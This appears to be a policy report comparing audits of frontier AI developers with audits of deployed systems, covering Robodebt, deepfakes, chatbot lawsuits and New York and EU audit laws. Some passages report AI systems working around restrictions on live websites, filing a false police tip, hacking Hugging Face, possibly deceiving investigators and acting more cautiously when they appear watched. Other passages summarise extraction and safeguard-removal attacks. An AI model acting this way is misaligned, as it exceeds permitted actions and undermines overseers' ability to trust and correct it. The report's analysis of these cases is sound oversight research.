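From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government looked for people it had overpaid in benefits. It took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly total was A$26,000, which averaged out to A$1,000 for every fortnight. The person had truthfully reported no income while unemployed, but now seemed to have hidden A$13,000.

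A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The AI Incident Database has an entry for Robodebt, although the scheme's calculation was simple enough for a pupil to do by hand. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", but officials had decided exactly how Robodebt would generate its debts. A recital to the EU's AI Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

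If Robodebt counts as AI, it dominates any list of people harmed by AI in official decisions. If it doesn't, a law on AI audits would have exempted one of the worst recorded failures of automated decision-making. A law could cover "automated decisions" instead, but that might include a café's staff rota. Listing particular decisions, as California did with dismissals, would avoid this problem if the law applied regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

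An audit might not have stopped Robodebt. An auditor could have found the flaw with a few dozen payslips, but government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that the averaging was unlawful without new legislation, and the officials responsible went ahead anyway. An audit would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the scheme had read it and acted.

### Sexual deepfakes and open image models

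"Nudify" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used in an incident of this kind, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and modify.

Most victims of sexual deepfakes are women and girls, and there are probably many of them. The child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and about 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. If that rate holds for all Americans that age, it would be roughly 2 million people. That estimate rests on only about 70 people who said yes, so the true figure could be quite different. The latest three-month batch in the AI Incident Database has 12 incidents of sexual deepfakes and related abuse.

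Stability AI reported using about 150,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours to train an early version of Stable Diffusion. The chips could have performed at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations in that time, about one-sixtieth of the EU threshold and one-six-hundredth of the one in the US state laws. The state laws also apply only to general-purpose models, so they might not cover an image generator, whatever its size.

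The developer could best have prevented this harm by removing sexual images from the training data before release. Stability AI did filter the data for a later version, but people could keep using the earlier one. After that, prevention depended on the companies that sold nudify apps and on the app stores, advertisers and payment firms that helped them reach customers. An audit won't make an app seller harmless if its whole business is making fake nudes, so prohibition is a better remedy for those sellers. But an audit of the model before release could have shown what people would use it for.

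This group of cases supports the claim that small models can do widespread harm. It is weaker support for auditing deployers.

### Frontier products

Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

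These are allegations, and it is very hard to establish what part a chatbot played in someone's death. Nobody knows how many people it has seriously harmed, or how many it has talked out of harming themselves. But OpenAI was clearly in the best position to reduce the harm, since it controlled both the model and the product. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published results that the default model gave a good response in about 40% of difficult self-harm conversations until July 2025 and in about 92% after an update that October. No school, parent or local regulator could have made a comparable change. This is strong evidence that upstream fixes can protect many people at once.

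Several of the private suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training it took 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the one in the US state laws. By that estimate, even a leading company's flagship model would not have counted as a frontier model in Illinois.

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, failed in a similar way with images. After an update in late December 2025, users could get it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Booth cites an estimate that it was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. Its developer, xAI, then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

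xAI is a frontier developer by any definition, and outside estimates put its main language models above 10^26 operations. But it hasn't published the training compute of the image model. The same company owned the model, the chatbot and the network on which the pictures spread, and it could have blocked such edits before the update. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is instructive, because xAI could change Grok for everyone within days while nobody can recall a downloaded model.

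Claude's misbehaviour on real websites did much less damage. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude took unintended actions on live sites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

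Nobody seems to have been hurt, but an audit of deployers would have helped least here, because Claude acted during Anthropic's own tests and internal work and there was no other deployer. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which it could have done earlier. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so the one that contacted the police was probably trained with well under 10^26 operations.

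The deadliest recent entry in the AI Incident Database doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. On February 28, 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, neither side of the audit debate can fairly cite this case as evidence.

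### How far the claim holds

Until about 2022, most harm from AI almost certainly came from systems other than frontier models, because few people used frontier models. But ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million by the end of 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. If chatbots seriously harmed even one in 20,000 of a billion users, that would be 50,000 people, more than the Dutch government had recognised by 2025 as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. Nobody knows the real rate, but it is no longer safe to assume that most harm comes from outside frontier models.

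The evidence that most recorded harm comes from systems other than frontier models is strongest for decisions that institutions make about people, such as benefits, arrests and medical care. The documented harm from these decisions comes overwhelmingly from narrow models and simple rules. The claim is probably false for psychological harm from chatbots, since the best-documented cases involve a few leading companies. It can't be checked for deepfakes and fraud, which make up most of the recorded incidents, while so many reports leave out the developer.

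The critics have a stronger case about what the frontier laws leave out. The table shows whether each model crossed a compute threshold and whether the harm was large enough to count as catastrophic under the Illinois law.

| Case | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Catastrophic under the Illinois law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits, facial recognition, health-care algorithm, Epic, Robodebt | No | No | No |
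| Nudify apps built on Stable Diffusion | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Grok's sexualised images | Unknown for the image model | Unknown for the image model | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | Unknown | Probably not | No |

An Illinois audit of OpenAI or xAI would therefore not have to cover self-harm conversations or sexualised images of real people, although both companies are large enough to need the audit. Legislators could correct that by widening the law's definition of harm, without requiring more companies to be audited, but this would not help people harmed by software that a benefits office or hospital uses.

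## Where a limited number of audits would prevent the most harm

Helping people harmed by a benefits office's software would require auditing that office, and there may not be enough auditors to check every such office and every frontier developer. A rough calculation can show which assumptions determine where auditors should go, though it can't settle the question.

### What an audit is worth

One way to compare two audits is to divide the harm that each prevents by the effort it takes:

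value of an audit = expected harm × share of that harm the audit removes ÷ effort

Expected harm here is the average yearly loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts as $10 million. The unit of effort is the auditor-month, one auditor's work for one month.

The numbers in this example are invented. An audit of a frontier developer takes 50 auditor-months, and an audit of a deployed system, such as the supermarket's hiring tool, takes one. Each audit removes 20% of the expected harm. The deployed system causes $500,000 of harm a year.

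Auditing the deployed system therefore prevents $100,000 of harm for one auditor-month. To match that, the frontier audit has to prevent 50 times as much, or $5 million, so the developer's expected yearly loss must be $25 million. That could be a 2.5% chance each year of a $1 billion event, or a 0.025% chance (one in 4,000) of a $100 billion event. The auditors should go to the developer if its expected loss is higher than $25 million, but they would do more good by auditing 50 deployed systems if it is lower.

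Fifty auditor-months is a plausible figure for a serious frontier audit. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to design standards for such audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $39,000 per person per month, so 50 auditor-months would cost about $1.9 million. Brundage and colleagues put their second-level audit at $1 million or more. At $39,000 per auditor-month, their lightest audit would take 8 to 16 auditor-months.

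Auditors also need computing power. METR spent about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI to investigate how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to a critic of the investigation (Ottenheimer, 2026, *METR DFIR Role*). The same amount would pay for another ten auditor-months. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that the debate over auditors' access has neglected how much data and compute they need, so any estimate of effort is still quite rough.

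Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Developer's expected yearly loss at break-even | As a yearly chance of a $1 billion event | As a yearly chance of a $100 billion event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| The frontier audit takes 10 auditor-months | $5 million | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| The frontier audit removes only 5% of the harm | $100 million | 10% | 0.1% |
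| The deployed system causes $50,000 of harm a year | $2.5 million | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| The deployed system causes $5 million of harm a year | $250 million | 25% | 0.25% |

The share of harm an audit would remove is the hardest number to defend. An Illinois audit might remove almost none if the developer's own framework is weak. Models may also behave better for testers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the request appeared to come from an AI company's employee. An auditor of a hiring tool can largely avoid this problem by examining the tool's past decisions.

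The harm from deployed systems varies even more. Robodebt unlawfully took about A$751 million from people over roughly four years, or nearly A$190 million a year. If one auditor-month could have removed 20% of that, a frontier audit would have prevented as much harm only if the developer's expected yearly loss was more than A$9 billion. But the officials in charge had already ignored their own lawyers, so an audit might have removed almost none of it. Many other deployed systems harm nobody. The case for auditing deployed systems therefore depends heavily on identifying the few harmful ones in advance, because audits of systems picked at random would mostly be wasted.

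The formula also compares one audit with another without accounting for how few frontier developers there are. Auditing ten of them would take 500 auditor-months, or about 42 people working for a year. A government with 200 auditors could do that and still have nearly 160 left for deployed systems, if the same people could do both kinds of audit.

### Rare disasters and frequent harms

Fifty deployed systems that each cause $500,000 of harm a year do the same expected damage as one developer with a 2.5% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. The deployed systems harm people every year, but the developer would have a 78% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Even with a yearly risk of 25%, it would have about a 6% chance of doing so. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer's risk is above or below the 2.5% break-even point.

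Insurers often price rare disasters, but they may not be able to price the risks of developing frontier models. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for these "fundamentally uncertain risks."

Forecasters disagree widely too. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave a median 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median among AI experts was 12%.

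Even the lower figure makes the frontier audit the better choice by a wide margin. Spread evenly over the years, it is a risk of about 0.03% a year. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so 800 million deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The expected loss is then more than $2 trillion a year, or over $200 billion for each of ten developers. That is more than 8,000 times the break-even figure of $25 million, so the frontier audit would still be the better choice if it removed only 0.003% of the harm instead of 20%.

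This helps explain why people who worry about extreme catastrophes often aren't moved by the number of people that hiring tools harm. But the result is fragile, because the size of the possible loss can't make up for knowing nothing about whether the audit works. Nobody could tell an audit that removes 0.003% of the risk of catastrophe from one that removes none, or from one that slightly increases the risk by giving a reckless company a clean report.

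A better argument for some early frontier audits is that they would produce evidence. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. An auditor who read a developer's internal incident reports might conclude that the risk was 100 times higher or lower than outsiders had thought. Learning that would be valuable even if the first audits prevented no harm. The audits would be much less useful if the developer could redact the important findings, and later audits would probably produce less new evidence than the first.

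### What the dollar figures leave out

Regulators can repair some ordinary harms afterwards, unlike a pandemic. If a regulator could later repair 80% of the deployed system's harm without an early audit, an audit could affect only the other $100,000 a year, and the break-even figure for the developer would fall from $25 million to $5 million.

However, other ordinary harms are permanent, such as the suicides that followed Robodebt or a death from untreated sepsis. A regulator also has to discover an error before repairing it, and that may take an audit. Irreversibility is a good reason to audit a model of any size before it is used where a mistake could kill someone.

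Measuring harm in dollars also undervalues harm to people who earn little. Suppose one hiring tool unlawfully rejects 100 cleaners, who each lose $20,000, and another unlawfully rejects 20 executives, who each lose $200,000. The second tool causes twice the financial loss ($4 million against $2 million) but wrongs a fifth as many people. Anti-discrimination law generally gives a cleaner the same right to fair consideration as an executive.

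A legislature might require audits for certain decisions without calculating how much harm they would prevent. For example, it could decide that nobody should go to prison partly because of a score that no independent person has checked. Supporters of frontier audits can also argue from rights, since a developer that takes a serious risk with other people's lives hasn't asked for their consent. Both arguments can justify a minimum number of audits, but neither is a basis for deciding where the remaining auditors should work.

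### Which faults a developer can fix for everyone

The example so far includes only the developer's own disasters. But if many products run on the developer's model, an audit that led the developer to fix a fault would also help the people those products affect.

Suppose 5,000 products run on the model and each causes $500,000 of harm a year, or $2.5 billion in total. If 1% of that harm comes from faults the developer could fix, the harm attributed to the developer rises by $25 million. Even if the risk of catastrophe were zero, the frontier audit would then break even. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the products' harm originates with the developer.

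Brundage and colleagues don't test this, but other researchers have studied particular faults, some of which are clearly in the model itself. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. After they reported the problem, ChatGPT began to refuse such requests. No customer could have removed the memorised text from the model. OpenAI didn't fully remove it either, since blocking one request leaves the text in the model, where someone could extract it another way.

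A hiring tool can also inherit bias from the language model it uses. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested how three language models ranked CVs when only the names were changed. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. A seller that used one of these models unchanged could pass the model's bias on to every customer.

But correcting a model may not correct the products built on it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues reduced the stereotypes in a language model, then fine-tuned it to recognise people's occupations from online biographies and to detect abusive comments. The correction did little to reduce discrimination in the finished classifiers. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained more of the discrimination than biases in the original model did. The model was tiny by today's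 standards, and many sellers now write instructions for a model instead of training it, so the finding probably applies best to products whose makers train the model much further.

Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. When they instead trained it on a widely used set of harmless instructions, the model complied with roughly 30% of harmful requests, up from about 5%. An auditor who tested only the original model would have missed these changes. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning service, so it could screen its customers' data and test the results, but the developer of a downloadable model can't screen the data other people train it on.

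Connecting a model to a company's own files can change the model's behaviour without any training. Bang An and colleagues tested this on 11 models in 2025. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions on its own and to 9.2% when it had documents to consult. The rate rose even when the documents themselves were safe.

Small changes to instructions can also affect how well a system performs. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the layout of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, could change a Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but the supermarket's software seller can still change the instructions the day after the developer's audit ends. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift", a term that also covers new tools and relaxed filters, and recommend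 continuous monitoring for it.

Finally, some harm depends on the staff who use a system. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. A developer could reduce the number of wrong suggestions, but a hospital decides who reads the scans and whether they form their own opinion before seeing the suggestion.

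People can also introduce bias by overriding a system's recommendations. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same risk level. An audit of the risk scores alone couldn't have found this difference.

These studies don't show what share of all downstream harm a developer could prevent. The share may be large for general chatbots. For example, ChatGPT responded well to many more conversations about self-harm after OpenAI updated it in October 2025. The share is probably smaller for systems that make decisions using an organisation's own data and rules. It is zero for systems that don't use a frontier model, such as the health-care algorithm and the Dutch benefits model.

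The upstream argument also supports a broader frontier audit than the one Illinois requires. An audit limited to catastrophic risk can't be expected to make CV rankings less biased in 5,000 products.

### How many auditors there are

Brundage and colleagues' figure of a few hundred frontier specialists dates from January 2026. More recent figures cover only parts of the field. METR had 35 staff in August and offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the organization could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people.

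EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October to examine its AI systems. If all six stayed for a year, they would spend 72 auditor-months on one company, more than the 50 in the invented example. Teams of six at five companies would take 30 of METR's 35 staff.

Some proposed laws would need far more auditors than Illinois will. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of models' catastrophic risks about every four months (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). If ten developers each had three models to evaluate, and each evaluation took 15 auditor-months, the evaluations would take 1,350 auditor-months a year. Ten yearly audits would take another 500. Together, this work would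 occupy about 154 people full-time, perhaps half of the existing specialists, many of whom already do research or test models for governments.

Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that ongoing audits were "a really intensive ask" but not impossible. US Representative Sara Jacobs, who is working on a federal bill, wants the government to do some of the work while independent organisations grow. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, which also gives those organisations time to grow. A newspaper column republished for accountants still complained that the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist" (Bramwell, 2026, *Column*).

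The wider market looks much larger. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. These include companies that sell software or check their own systems, and independent assurance firms are only a small part of the market. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that only 84 of the 524 companies specialise in AI assurance. It also cites a 2022 survey of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing, which found that only 37% of them had ever taken part in an audit.

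The quality of this work is also uncertain. The UK government found that no UK-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance, and that it was unclear what combination of skills auditors needed. It promised a consortium to develop the profession and launched it in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). The 12,500 employees should not all be counted as available auditors.

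AI could help auditors do more work. METR used an OpenAI model to analyse evidence in the Hugging Face investigation. But Ottenheimer points out that this model had taken part in the incident, and that METR admitted it might not have noticed if the model had deceived it. Auditors who rely on the AI of the company they are auditing may save months of work but make their conclusions less trustworthy.

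### Whether one auditor can do the other's job

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the team that built the system, because it can't check the work of a role it lacks. By that standard, the two kinds of auditor are mostly not interchangeable. Testing whether a model can help make a virus takes biologists and people who know how to draw out a model's abilities. Auditing the supermarket's hiring tool takes a statistician, someone who knows employment law, and interviews with the recruiters.

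The overlap is greater for other parts of a frontier audit. Brundage and colleagues note that conventional security audits are already mature and that some leading developers use them, although few auditors know how to protect a model from theft or tampering. They suggest that large professional firms could work with small specialist groups, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. Some conventional firms are already interested. Desai (2026), who writes in *Schellman CEO* about independent assessments under a White House agreement on AI, runs a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

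An Illinois audit may need fewer specialists than talk of a shortage suggests. An experienced compliance auditor can check whether a company ran a test when its framework required it and whether the right manager approved a release. That auditor probably couldn't judge whether the test was any good, so a stronger law that required this judgment would be limited by the shortage much sooner.

So the choice between one frontier audit and 50 audits of deployed systems is partly artificial. Assigning a specialist in biological weapons to the supermarket audit would waste rare skills, and 50 experts in employment discrimination couldn't replace that specialist. The two kinds of audit do compete for lawyers, statisticians and investigators who could do either, and for public money to train more of them. The calculation is still useful for allocating those people and that money. For the few hundred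 frontier specialists, it is more practical to ask which developer they should examine first.

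## How audits of deployed systems have worked in practice

The comparison between one frontier audit and 50 audits of deployed systems assumed that every audit removes 20% of the harm. Nobody has measured the true share for deployed systems, although New York City and the EU have had audit laws in force since 2023. Researchers have studied the published audits, many of which were probably too weak to remove much harm.

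### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The law took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

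The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

With the supermarket's original cut-off, women passed at 90% of the men's rate, so their impact ratio is 0.9. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

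For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The employer's cut-off does not affect the result. Suppose the median in the supermarket example is 5, and 480 of the 1,000 men and 420 of the 1,000 women score higher. The women's ratio is then 0.42 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.88. When the chain raised its cut-off to 8, women passed at 65% of the men's rate, but an auditor who followed the city's formula would still report 0.88.

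The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In an example from New York City's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, but as a result the first published audits left out a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

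The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool without breaking this law. But federal discrimination law still applies, and under it a ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation or help a rejected applicant sue.

### Deciding who is covered

The law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

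If the supermarket gives the tool's score 50% of the weight, the recruiter's opinion 30% and a questionnaire 20%, it needs an audit. If it gives the score and the recruiter's opinion 40% each, it doesn't, even though the software is identical and it may reject many of the same people. The supermarket makes this judgement itself, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge it.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Civil-society groups had warned about this wording when the city consulted on the rules.

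In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a motivated job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell a company that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

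One company replied it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that the law was making some employers more cautious. The audit requirement may have caused this caution, but it helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software discriminate less than the software did. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

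### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from the first audits were below 0.8, which looked reassuring. However, auditors had told researchers in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer can save money by hiding a bad audit result, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost a large employer much more. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to comply with the law.

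Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if just one is below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

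The law made some worrying figures public, but it is hard to know how far to trust any of the figures, because in 83% of the audits the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants have not given their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it selected them all.

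Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, under deliberately extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which is still high.

Some audits hardly examined the tool. The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, however biased the real tool is. Another audit that used only test data showed every result in green on a dashboard.

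Even audits based on real applicants could reveal little about a particular employer. The rules let several employers pool their data, and reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to contain some identical results for tools sold by HireVue. Someone rejected by JetBlue couldn't tell from its report how the tool had treated JetBlue's own applicants.

Auditors described similar problems to Groves and colleagues. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software company usually holds the data. Auditors said these companies often resisted sharing it, citing trade secrets, sensitive data or confidentiality agreements. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Another auditor said there are so few rules on how to choose the data that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with "stellar results".

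New York City's rules set the formula auditors must use, but not much of the other work needed to produce a meaningful result. As Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The auditors did report some benefits. A few clients became more open with their data after early results revealed a problem, and one auditor thought the process had taught staff that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Another compared the law to a first pancake, meaning that it was a flawed but necessary start.

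### Complaints that never arrived

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, and 75% never reached the department.

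The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. City staff had not followed their own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

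This is a weak defence, because a department that loses most complaints can't treat the lack of complaints as evidence that employers obey the law, particularly when applicants often don't know that software rejected them. It is less clear how much more the department could legally do. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement.

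Enforcement may improve. Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that it will be more aggressive in general, with more money and staff.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of deciding who is covered. It requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform and search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies must publish their user numbers, and the European Commission names the services that qualify.

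These audits cover much more than AI. They check whether a company meets its duties on illegal content, advertising, the systems that recommend posts and videos, and assessing risks to society. The auditor must aim for "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. The Commission can fine companies that break the law up to 6% of their worldwide yearly turnover.

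The companies pay for these audits, and large accounting firms carry out most of them. The law restricts what other services an auditor may sell to the company and bans fees that depend on the result. Even with these rules, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asked whether a firm such as PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta or Google if it also audited that company's accounts. It also doubted that accountants could properly supervise the specialists they hired to examine algorithms.

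Most of the first reports came out in late 2024, and many of the overall opinions were negative. Auditors are evidently willing to criticise the companies that pay them, at least on some points. But failing a single obligation was enough for a negative opinion, so readers couldn't tell from the overall opinion whether a company had a faulty advertising archive or was ignoring serious risks to children. A negative opinion is also less embarrassing when many competitors have one too.

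Researchers and campaigners complained that auditors had often judged platforms against benchmarks the platforms had proposed. Some auditors mostly checked that the company had assessed risks to society, and paid less attention to whether its conclusions were right. Some also gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, perhaps to avoid prejudging a legal case. But the public most needed an independent view on those obligations.

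The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened before any of these audit reports existed. The audits may have given officials useful information in other cases, and companies promised changes in response to them. It is much harder to establish whether those changes made the platforms safer for users.

### Self-assessment in Europe and Colorado

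The EU's AI Act has a long list of high-risk uses. For most of them, the company that provides the system checks its own work, although people sometimes describe the law as requiring audits of them all.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before it goes on the market | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
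| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise an outside assessor | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | The outside assessor for the product | August 2, 2028 |

The duties for the uses in the first two rows were originally due in August 2026, and those for products in August 2027. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

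The seller of the supermarket's hiring tool will therefore have to document the tool, test it, manage its risks and declare that it complies, but no independent auditor has to confirm any of this. The supermarket must assign someone to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. National authorities can inspect both companies and may well catch serious failures, but these inspections are not routine audits.

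The Dutch tax authority's benefits model would probably have counted as high-risk under these rules. Since the authority built the model, it would also have been the provider and would have assessed its own system. It would also have had to assess the effects on people's rights. That assessment might have drawn attention to the use of nationality, but the authority would have carried it out itself.

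Providers can argue that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a minor preparatory task. This discretion is similar to what employers have in New York, but narrower, because it doesn't extend to systems that profile people. Software that scores job applicants should therefore remain covered even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

A 2024 Colorado law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, notify the people affected and offer an appeal against an unfavourable decision, but the law didn't require an independent audit.

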